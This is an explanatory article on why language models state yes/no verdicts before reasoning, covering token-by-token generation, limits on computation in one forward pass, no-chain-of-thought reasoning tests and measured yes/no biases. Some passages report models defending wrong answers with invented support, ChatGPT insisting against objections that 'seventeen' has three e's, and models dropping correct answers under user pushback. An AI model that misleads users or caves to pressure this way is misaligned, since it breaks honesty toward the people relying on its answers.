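# Why language models answer before they reason, and why their answers then contradict themselves

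## What goes wrong when a model answers first and reasons afterwards?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Each prediction adds a short piece to the response, and an ordinary language model cannot go back and change earlier pieces. This causes trouble with yes/no questions, because models often give the verdict before their reasons. If the opening word is wrong, the response may go on to argue for something false, or it may begin with "no" and end with "yes".

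Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, reported how several models answered in January 2026 when asked whether 2027 is next year. ChatGPT, in the free version of its 5.2 model, opened with "No" and a smiley and added that 2027 is not next year. It then wrote "Wait — sorry, let me restate that clearly" and concluded that it is. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also opened with "No", then gave the date as 15 January 2026 and worked out that next year would be 2027 before stopping to reconsider. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, also answered no, but did not correct itself. It gave the current year as 2026 and placed 2027 two years away, "meaning next year is 2028, and the year after that is 2027". Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly.

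All three wrong answers contain the correct current year, so the systems had the date and only had to add one to 2026.

A second AI Overview made a different mistake, giving the current year as 2025. The news site Storyboard18 reported a similar Overview that gave 2026 as next year. If the year were 2025, "no" would be the right answer. The system may have started from a wrong date and reasoned correctly from it, or it may have answered "no" first and then produced a wrong date to fit, and the finished text would look the same in both cases.

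### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the model runs its network once over the prompt and everything written so far, which is called a forward pass. Each pass goes through a fixed stack of layers and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the next forward pass begins. This process is called left-to-right, or autoregressive, generation.

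Suppose the first forward pass gives "No" a probability of 55 percent and "Yes" 45 percent. Greedy decoding will output "No" every time, and sampling will output "Yes" in about 45 runs out of 100. Either way, the text doesn't show that the probabilities were close. It starts with an unqualified "No" or "Yes", and the rest of the response has to continue from there.

In symbols, let x be the prompt and y the response, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the whole response is

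p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together one factor for each token, which is the probability of that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. When a response opens with its verdict, the first factor is p(y₁ | x), which is conditioned on the question but not on any explanation, because none has been written yet. Every later factor is conditioned on the verdict too. If v is the verdict and r is the reasons, an answer-first response has probability p(v | x) · p(r | x, v). A reasoning-first response has probability p(r | x) · p(v | x, r), so its verdict can draw on the written reasons.

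The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence, including the sentences of a person who thought before speaking, so it does not by itself make a wrong verdict likely. A perfect predictor would give "Yes" a probability equal to the total probability of all responses beginning with "Yes", and so would in effect have weighed every possible explanation in advance. A real model has to estimate that total in a single forward pass, which can do only a limited amount of computation. But adding one to 2026 is surely within that limit, so the limit cannot fully explain the 2027 answers.

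*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) suggests that language models reproduce a habit of human speech, in which people usually say yes or no before they explain. It suggests this is especially true after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model that only continues documents into an assistant that follows requests. In the paper's tests, ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered before explaining more than 95 percent of the time, and often supported a wrong answer with claims that the same models rejected when asked about them separately. A person who opens with "no" has usually done some thinking first, but that thinking doesn't appear in the text. A model trained on such text can learn to put the answer first without learning to do the thinking that preceded it.

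The explanation is also not a report of how the model reached its verdict. *PatchLens* (2026), a work on explaining the insides of language models to non-experts, includes a quiz question about a model that gives a coherent explanation when a user asks why it gave its answer. The correct option is that the explanation is generated text, "predicted the same way as any other answer", with no record of internal steps behind it. A model generates an explanation that follows the verdict within the same response in the same way.

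The alternative is to put the reasons first. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought, often in a part of the output that the user does not see. In *Is 2026 next year*, bryan, a user of the search engine Kagi, arrived at the same idea after asking its AI that question in 2025. He wanted the reply to state the current year, then the next year, and only then "yes". He wrote that answers to binary questions should "begin with thinking out loud before arriving at the ...".

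### What can follow a wrong verdict

Once a wrong "yes" or "no" is on the page, the response can defend it, retract it openly, or contradict it without saying so.

In a defence, the response keeps its verdict and gives reasons for it. The AI Overview's calendar, which put 2028 ahead of 2027, is one example. Zhang and colleagues give others that are easier to check. GPT-4 answered that 10733 is not prime and factored it into 3 × 3577, which equals 10731. Asked whether a series of flights connected two cities, GPT-4 answered yes and gave a route that included a flight from City K to City G that the prompt did not list.

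*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a stranger defence from September 2026, in a video where a content creator known as Husk asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three, then spelled the word out with all four e's. Although the spelling contradicted its answer, ChatGPT presented it as support, concluding, "Those are three e's." It repeated this answer through several objections. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one.

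A model can also do the opposite and retract its answer. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, define retraction as a model's immediate acknowledgement that the answer it has just generated is wrong or does not fully meet the request. The acknowledgement must be spontaneous, so a correction that the user asks for does not count, but the model need not then give a correct answer. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both retracted in the 2027 case and then reached the right answer. Retraction was rare among the ordinary chat models that Yang and Jia tested. They left out reasoning models, which they say retract frequently.

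Chat interfaces usually display a response while the model is writing it. *The Streaming Response That Contradicts Itself* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that a reader may take the first sentence as the answer and act on it before the model retracts it. A test that scores only the final position would mark the same response as correct.

In the last case, the response contradicts its first answer without acknowledging it. The LessWrong forum post *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive December* has an example. Its author asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether there had been a US presidential election the week before. The reply began with "Yes" and a mention of the elections of 7 November 2023, but the next sentence stated that there hadn't been a presidential election that year. (The reply also had the wrong year, but "Yes" was wrong for both 2023 and 2025.) Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?*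 (2025) has a shorter example, an AI Overview stating both that it was 2025 and that it was not.

The boundaries are not always sharp. In its answer about 2027, Claude first said "No" and then said that next year would be 2027. This was an unacknowledged contradiction until Claude added "wait, let me reconsider that", which made it a retraction.

There is no seahorse emoji, but Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* describes how ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4 said there was one and then produced one wrong emoji after another. Claude offered and retracted a unicorn, then a wave, apologised for the confusion, and ended by maintaining that "there is definitely a seahorse emoji". It retracted each wrong emoji but not its original mistake, which was saying that a seahorse emoji exists.

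### "Yes but no" answers

A "yes but no" answer is one whose later text contradicts its opening verdict, openly or not. The term also covers answers that start with "no" and end with "yes". It excludes defences, in which the explanation at least agrees with the verdict.

"Yes but no" is an informal name, and the nearest research term, "self-contradiction", is broader. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) uses it for cases where a model generates two contradictory sentences within the same context. In a "yes but no" answer, one of the two is the verdict, which is the part most readers wanted.

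The closest thing to a count of these contradictions comes from software engineering. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. Two of their three prompts asked for a verdict first and an explanation afterwards. GPT-4o then compared each explanation with its verdict, under instructions to ignore whether the code was correct, and labelled the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. For each contradiction, it also noted whether the verdict accepted code that the explanation faulted, or the reverse.

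| Model | Contradictions | Most common direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | "No", but the explanation favours the code (93%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | "Yes", but the explanation finds fault (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | "Yes", but the explanation finds fault (73%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | "Yes", but the explanation finds fault (72%) |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, contradicted itself more evenly in both directions. Even Mistral's 158 contradictions were less than 6 percent of its more than 2,800 verdicts under the two prompts. The share among answers with an explanation is probably higher, because one of the prompts asked for reasons only after a "no". The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested. The differences in direction are too large for that alone to explain, and they suggest that models differ in whether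 they tend to say "yes" or "no" too early.

Several other things can be mistaken for a "yes but no" answer, most commonly a properly qualified answer. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), a blogger asks ChatGPT whether something is possible and learns that it is, "but you need to use the OpenAI Responses API". The "but" adds a condition, and the "yes" still holds. Readers can tell the two kinds of answer apart by covering the first word and checking which verdict the rest supports. The rest of the programming answer still supports "yes", while the rest of the election answer supports "no". The question was about a presidential election, and according to the second sentence there wasn't one, so reading the reply as "yes, there were elections, though not for president" doesn't remove the contradiction.

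A model can also reverse its answer when a user objects. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a test by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers argued against climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 models gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The objection, which is new text in the prompt, causes these reversals, whereas a "yes but no" answer reverses without one. But the model's own earlier text also affects its answers in later turns. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports that showing a model its earlier reasoning and answer again protects a correct answer against bad advice, but also keeps good advice from correcting a wrong one. The protection holds even when the prompt attributes the earlier answer to someone else.

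Finally, a model may give different verdicts on the same question in separate runs. A colleague of the blogger who got a "yes" from ChatGPT had just asked it essentially the same question and got a "no". Each reply was coherent by itself, and the difference may have come from the wording, the account settings or the earlier conversation. Researchers measure this stability by repeating the question. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, defines verdict consistency as the share of claims on which three runs produce the same verdict. A model could score perfectly on this measure even if its explanations contradicted its verdicts every time.

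Different verdicts from the same prompt don't show that the model had settled on different answers beforehand. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. The user tells a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". After that reply, the model's state depends only on the prompt and the word "DONE", so it is identical in every run. If the user then asks for the number, and one run gives 7 and another gives 3, the difference arose when decoding picked the token. Likewise, if two runs of an identical prompt open with "yes" and "no", they did not differ until decoding picked the first word.

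## How much can a model work out before its first word?

A model that opens with "yes" or "no" has to compute its answer in the forward pass that produces that word. The pass can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence, because each layer works on the output of the one below. A longer prompt gives a standard network more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers.

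Most current language models are transformers, a type of network in which results move upwards through the layers and forwards through the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through a written token. The next pass reads that token at the first layer and can build on it.

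### A flight question, hop by hop

Suppose a user lists seven flights in a prompt: H to B, D to G, A to F, C to H, E to I, F to C and G to E. The user then asks whether a traveller can get from A to B. The answer is yes, through F, C and H.

To find this route in one pass, the network can look up the flight from A, which goes to F, and then the flight from F, which goes to C. It can't start the second lookup until it has finished the first, because the second starts from the city that the first one finds. Each lookup, or hop, therefore has to happen in a later layer than the one before. If a hop took two layers, this route would take eight, and a network with 32 layers would fail on any route longer than 16 flights.

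A quicker method is to extend every route at once. The early layers join pairs of flights into routes from A to C, F to H, C to B, D to E and G to I. The next layers join those routes, so A to C and C to B become A to B. Each round doubles the length of the routes, so two rounds cover four flights and ten rounds cover 1,024. But a model would have to learn this method in training, and it may not.

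Written steps make the problem much easier. The model first writes that the flight from A goes to F. Because F is now in the text, the model needs only one lookup to find the next stop. It finds C, H and B this way, with one lookup each. If the verdict comes last, the model only has to check that the written route ends at B. Longer routes need more text but no more layers. A model that answers first can trace the route in the same way, but only after it has written "yes" or "no".

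### What one pass can compute in theory

Computer scientists describe this kind of limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it for every input length n, within limits on the circuits' size and depth. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, must stay below a fixed limit however long the input gets. With enough processors working in parallel, such a circuit takes no longer on a long input than on a short one.

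William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and "log precision", meaning that for an input of n tokens, the network stores each number in at most a constant times log n bits. The circuits are also uniform, meaning that a single program with very little memory can construct the right circuit for any n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond practical use, so rounding is not the main reason for the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal trace it to the high parallelism that lets developers train transformers at enormous scale, and they expect similar limits in any other type of network that scales the same way.

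The flight question is an example of graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, explain that if common conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve it for all input sizes. The theorem about TC⁰ is proved, but the claim that connectivity lies outside TC⁰ depends on those conjectures.

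The same two researchers studied what a transformer gains by writing out steps before it answers, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The gain depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the input length, n. If it grows only as fast as log n, which is about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens, the transformer gains little. A later proof showed that with so few steps it can still solve only problems in TC⁰. If the number of steps grows as a polynomial in n, it can solve problems that no transformer can solve in a single pass.

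*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a puzzle similar to following shuffled cups. The input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, and the model has to name the single rearrangement with the same effect as the whole list. There are 60 possible answers, so guessing succeeds 1.7 percent of the time. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every item solved lists of every length up to 128. With filler in place of those results, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent.

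When trained to answer without writing anything first, a model with 2 layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, one with 4 layers about 30, and one with 8 layers about 110. All three handled well over one rearrangement per layer, but each had a limit that longer lists did not raise.

In the same experiments, models that wrote down only every second running result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. This looks like a failure of training rather than a limit of depth, because a network that can follow 30 rearrangements should easily combine two in one pass.

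### Small questions and deeper networks

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but the questions people ask have a fixed size. For any fixed size, a large enough network could in principle store every answer. There are only 9,000 four-digit numbers, so the theorems don't rule out a model that recognises the primes among them in one pass. The model wouldn't need to memorise them. Any four-digit number that isn't prime has a prime factor below 100, and the network could try dividing by all 25 primes below 100 at once, because none of the divisions depends on another.

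Small flight maps are within reach too. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper describes a transformer that uses the doubling method to decide connectivity among n points. It needs

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 128 points, log₂ n is 7, so 32 layers are enough, which is the depth of some small open models. With 80 layers the limit is above two billion points.

This transformer is less ordinary than its layer count suggests. It needs n³ blank padding tokens, which is more than two million for 128 points. Some of its attention heads, the parts that fetch information from other tokens, can also use later tokens, while those of an ordinary language model can use only earlier ones. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In one such case, He and colleagues trained models on an easier version of their puzzle, which one pass can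 solve in theory, but the models reached only about 25 percent accuracy on lists of 128.

The limit changes a lot if depth can grow with the input, even slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve connectivity for every n if it repeats a block of layers about log n times. Without extra depth, the number of written steps would have to grow faster than log n, or the network's width faster than any polynomial. They also trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on the rearrangement puzzle, and the longest list a network could handle doubled with about every 4.8 layers added. In the networks of He and colleagues, that length grew faster, nearly quadrupling between 4 and 8 layers, so the rate seems to depend on the training and on how success is measured.

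Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimated how much depth real models have between one token and the next by counting the longest series of basic operations in which each needs the result of the one before. The count was at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and at most 11,662 for the larger Gemma 3 27B. A basic operation here is as small as one addition or multiplication, and a single lookup uses many of them, so these counts don't mean that the models can look up thousands of flights in sequence.

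*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) uses a similar measure and finds that it has grown slowly in open models in recent years. Developers have mostly increased sequential computation by having models write more reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a partial exception. Fortune (2026) described reports that it uses "recurrent depth", running some layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI researchers responded critically. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as adding ordinary layers does. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but they think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the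 models just before it. That would raise the limit on sequential steps but not remove it.

### Scores without written reasoning

The theory does not establish how much trained models work out in practice. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a test of questions that chain several facts together. One question was which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Models had to answer immediately, and any words before the answer counted as an error. Greenblatt chose facts that are rarely mentioned together, so that models could not just remember the combination.

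In some runs he added filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler contains no reasoning, but it gives the network more positions to work on in parallel.

| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops, with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions right and 3.9 percent of the three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The models knew the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single hops correctly, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could reason in writing first.

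The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt used the prompt to discourage reasoning and counted any response that contained it as wrong. He estimated a bit less than a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

A second experiment compares steps a model can do in parallel with steps it has to do in order. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numbers the model had to recall, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 percent. The model can recall both numbers at the same time. When he asked instead for the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3 percent and Gemini to 36.0 percent. The extra step is easy by itself, but the model can't start it until it has the sum.

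Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. That is harder than adding one to 2026, which suggests that limited computation doesn't explain the wrong answers about 2027.

In a flight question, the facts are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Greenblatt tested something similar by giving Opus 4.5 a table of all possible answers for each hop. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75 percent of the four-hop questions. Much of the difficulty in the original test therefore seems to come from recalling one fact after another, rather than from chaining alone.

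Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. He and colleagues put their rearrangement puzzle into words for the open Qwen3 models, with a table in the prompt showing what each rotation of an object does. Qwen3-32B got 62 percent of the four-rotation puzzles right with written reasoning, while no Qwen3 model got more than 3 percent without it. The models did equally badly without reasoning on versions that one pass can solve in principle, so something other than the theoretical limit must have stopped them, and the low scores don't confirm the theory.

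Two other studies found that knowing each fact isn't enough to combine them. In *Omanic* (2026), models that answered directly got only about 60 percent of multi-hop questions right, even when they had answered each hop correctly on its own. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. They failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. How a model learned a fact seems to matter, so scores from one set of questions may not carry over to another.

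Models can answer some math problems at once but depend heavily on written reasoning for harder ones. In an earlier experiment, Greenblatt gave models about 900 mostly easy competition problems. Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of them with no written reasoning and 51 percent with filler. He and colleagues also replaced the finished reasoning of four open reasoning models with filler before the answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. On the 2024 AIME, a harder contest for high school students, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found the same pattern. Models solved around 20 percent of school-level problems in languages such as French and Chinese before writing any steps, but this ability was largely undetectable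 on AIME problems.

Some of these tests have since become too easy for the strongest models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, tried to measure how long a task Astra can complete without written reasoning, based on how long the task would take a person. Astra did so well on most of the tasks that the estimate depends on assumptions about harder ones. One of the researchers imagined adding three sets of problems that take people 32, 64 and 128 hours. If Astra failed them all, the estimate would fall to 60 minutes, with a range from 11 minutes to almost 6 hours.

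Yet Astra scored poorly on some short puzzles, including Sudoku and KenKen, a similar grid puzzle with arithmetic. A solver usually has to fill in one number before working out the next. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do it in one pass. The number of steps that depend on earlier ones is probably a better guide.

### Planning ahead

A model that writes one token at a time can still prepare for words it hasn't written yet. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another and the model's output. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as a word or a place. The researchers found that when the model writes rhyming poetry, it identifies possible rhyme words before it begins each line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*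 describes a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". By the line break, features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active, and the model wrote the next line to end in "rabbit".

The same research found that a model worked through a two-hop question internally. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model represented "Texas" before it produced "Austin", and the researchers could alter that intermediate step.

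A model's prediction of a later word can affect even the first word of its response. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers gives the example of asking Claude what someone who studies the stars is called. To begin with "An" rather than "A", Claude must already predict that "astronomer" will follow.

A verdict, like that "An", has to fit words that come later, but it can take more work to choose. The model needs one act of recall to find "astronomer" and little more to find a rhyme for "grab it". It also writes most of a line before it reaches "rabbit", so it can still change the planned rhyme. To start an answer about a long flight route with the right "yes" or "no", it would have to trace the whole route in one pass, and it could not change the word afterwards. Writing from left to right therefore limits computation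 and revision, but it doesn't prevent a model from looking ahead.

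## What besides the facts decides whether the first word is yes or no?

A model can easily add one to 2026 in a single pass, so a wrong "no" about 2027 probably has another cause. Part of the explanation is that the model gives a verdict before writing anything else.

### The habit of answering first

Zhang and colleagues suggested that models copy this habit from human speech and that instruction tuning strengthens it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about the tuning. It compares instruction-tuned models with their base versions, the same models before tuning. When the prompt was a short factual question, the tuned Qwen3.5 models started their answer with the first token. The base versions tended to start with a blank line, which had a probability above 90 percent in the models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters (the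 numbers that training adjusts).

Tuning therefore moved the answer forward, but it did not replace any reasoning, because a blank line contains none.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible. Developers usually train a model on example answers and then on people's ratings of its own answers. If most of the examples for yes/no questions open with the verdict, the model will learn to do the same. Raters may prefer replies that get to the point, and developers may ask for such replies in their guidelines. These explanations are plausible but remain conjecture, because Yeom and colleagues compared finished models and did not examine the training data or the ratings.

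The habit explains why the first word is a verdict. It doesn't explain why a model would pick the wrong one.

### The pull of a word, a place and a verdict

Suppose a user asks a model whether it approves of a plan, and then asks in a separate conversation whether it opposes the plan. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, but some models answer "no" to both.

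*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured this in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang ran them in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings and collected 1.35 million answers about 20 moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, one option does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Most prompts allowed only a single word or label as the answer. The test compares a model's answers with each other, so it works even though moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer.

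Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the greater-good course when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the probability that it chooses the same course when "no" stands for it. The pull is

b = p₊ − p₋

If the answer depends only on the model's view of the dilemma, the two probabilities are equal and b is zero. A model that always answers "no" denies both approving of the course and opposing it, so p₊ is 0, p₋ is 1 and b is −1. For a model that always answers "yes", b is +1.

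A result near −1 could still have more than one cause. In a prompt that ends with "Answer ONLY with yes or no", the word "no" is also the last option on the page, and the model may favour the last option whatever it is. Huang therefore repeated the questions with "no" before "yes". If b₁ is the result with "yes" first and b₂ the result with "no" first, then

word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

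Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" reverses a pull towards a position but not a pull towards a word. The average of b over the two orders therefore measures the pull towards a word, and half the difference measures the pull towards a position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first. That gives a pull of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the last option.

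A model that tends to answer "yes" may favour the word itself, or it may favour affirming in whatever words. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with labels, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Other versions swapped the meaning of the letters, the order of the options, or "approve" and "oppose", giving eight versions in all. If a model still tends to affirm across all eight, neither the letter nor its position can be the reason. The swaps were necessary because the letters were not neutral either. Sonnet 4.5 favoured B over A by 0.40.

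| Model, without reasoning | Yes/no result, "yes" first | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 favored the word "no" but didn't favor rejecting things. When letters replaced the words, it affirmed and rejected about equally often. Luna looks almost unbiased when answering yes or no, but with letters it leaned strongly towards affirming, whether the question was about approving or opposing. It leaned nearly as strongly with the labels 1 and 2, and with plus and minus signs.

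Luna's result is hard to interpret because "yes" is also an affirmative verdict, so a general tendency to affirm should have shown up in the yes/no format too. This may be partly because approving and opposing are not exact opposites, since a person can do neither. In a further test, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so that "yes" stood for the greater-good course in one version and for the rule in the other. Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and in the yes/no format it now leaned towards "no", at −0.35. Luna's bias therefore seems to depend on how the question is worded. Sonnet 4.5 kept its strong bias towards "no" under the new wording, at −0.96.

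The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less certain than they look, because fewer than half of its planned sets of matching yes/no prompts produced usable answers to every prompt.

Sonnet 4.5 had a preference, but the yes/no format often hid it. Huang let the models state in their own words what they would do, and had other models classify the replies. Sonnet 4.5 chose a course in 1,063 of 1,080 replies. This is evidence against another possible objection, that a model which says "no" to both questions is declining to take sides.

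Every configuration showed at least one measurable bias, and 20 of the 23 still did under a stricter statistical test. In the yes/no format, the two Gemini models favoured the option listed first, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the one listed last. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

### Close calls

A pull matters most when the model is nearly undecided. Huang had the models rate both courses of action on numerical scales, which gives each dilemma a stance θ between −1 and +1, with zero as a tie. The yes/no answers then roughly follow

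p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. The value m is the strength of the pull, and s sets how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other as its stance changes.

For Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, Huang's fit for the pull of the word gives m = −0.23 and s = 0.22. On a tied dilemma, the formula predicts that Opus 5 will choose the greater-good course 26 percent of the time if "yes" means choosing it and 74 percent of the time if "no" does. On a dilemma with a stance of 0.8, it predicts 93 and 99 percent, so the word's pull makes little difference.

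On factual questions too, a bias toward "yes" or "no" may decide the first word only when a single pass through the model leaves the two verdicts nearly tied. Huang did not test factual questions. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that opened with "No" when asked about 2027, which fits its bias toward "no" in the dilemmas, but one answer is weak evidence. In Jin and Chen's programming test, Sonnet 4.5 contradicted its own verdicts roughly equally in both directions, which is some evidence against a general preference for "no".

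### What reasoning changed

Huang also asked most of the models to reason before answering. The yes/no result moved closer to zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, by 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and by 0.28 for Opus 5. Luna's yes/no result stayed at about −0.08, but its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort.

Reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no pull without reasoning (+0.01), but the pull was +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort nearly removed the preference for the last option but left the preference for the word "no" in place.

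Models don't always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1 percent of its answers, and Luna wrote none in 60.5 percent. Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens in one configuration and typically used seven. Sonnet 4.5 typically used 476, so its improvement did come with reasoning.

### When the right answer has the probability but loses

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, which isn't always the start of the most probable answer. To measure the difference, Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer. The sum is the probability mass on the correct concept:

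P_mass = Σ p(v | x), for all tokens v in S

Here x is the prompt and S is the set of those first tokens.

In one of their examples, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gives the openings of these names a total probability of 0.501, with 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C", 0.115 for "St" and a little more for other forms. Greedy decoding still picks "Mos", the start of a different answer, because it is the most probable single token at 0.312.

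The same thing could happen with verdicts. An affirmative reply can begin with "Yes", with "Correct" or by restating the question. If these openings split the probability of an affirmative reply, "No" can be the most likely opening even when its probability is below half. This is only a possibility, because Yeom and colleagues tested trivia and multiple-choice questions, not yes/no questions.

Nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models each answered 3,000 short factual questions with greedy decoding. A wrong answer counted as a commitment failure if the model had put a probability mass of at least 0.2 on the correct concept. Commitment failures made up 16 percent of the errors in the smallest models, and the share rose with size to 47 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. Raising the threshold to 0.4 lowers the share for that model to 37 percent.

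These figures probably overstate how often the models knew the answer. In about 80 percent of the commitment failures, the first token was right and the continuation was wrong. For instance, the model might write "Adam Levine" when the correct answer is Adam Smith. All the probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, although most of it may have been for Adam Levine from the start.

Without those cases, between 2.9 and 10.2 percent of errors remain. In these, the model gave the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2 but began with a token that doesn't fit it. Even this range may be too high, because a token such as "Saint" can begin many names. A probability of 0.2 is also low. If a model gives the right answer 0.2 and a wrong one 0.6, it has simply got the question wrong, and it is generous to call this a failure to use its knowledge.

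Competing spellings explain few of the errors in large tuned models. Yeom and colleagues grouped the different openings of each answer and chose the most probable group. This corrected only 2.4 percent of the errors with a wrong first token in the tuned Llama 3.1 70B and 1.8 percent in the tuned Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 5.7 and 6.7 percent in their base versions. In the large tuned models, one spelling already had nearly all the correct answer's probability, but a wrong token was more probable. The Saint Basil's example is therefore more typical of small models and base models.

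### More confident first tokens

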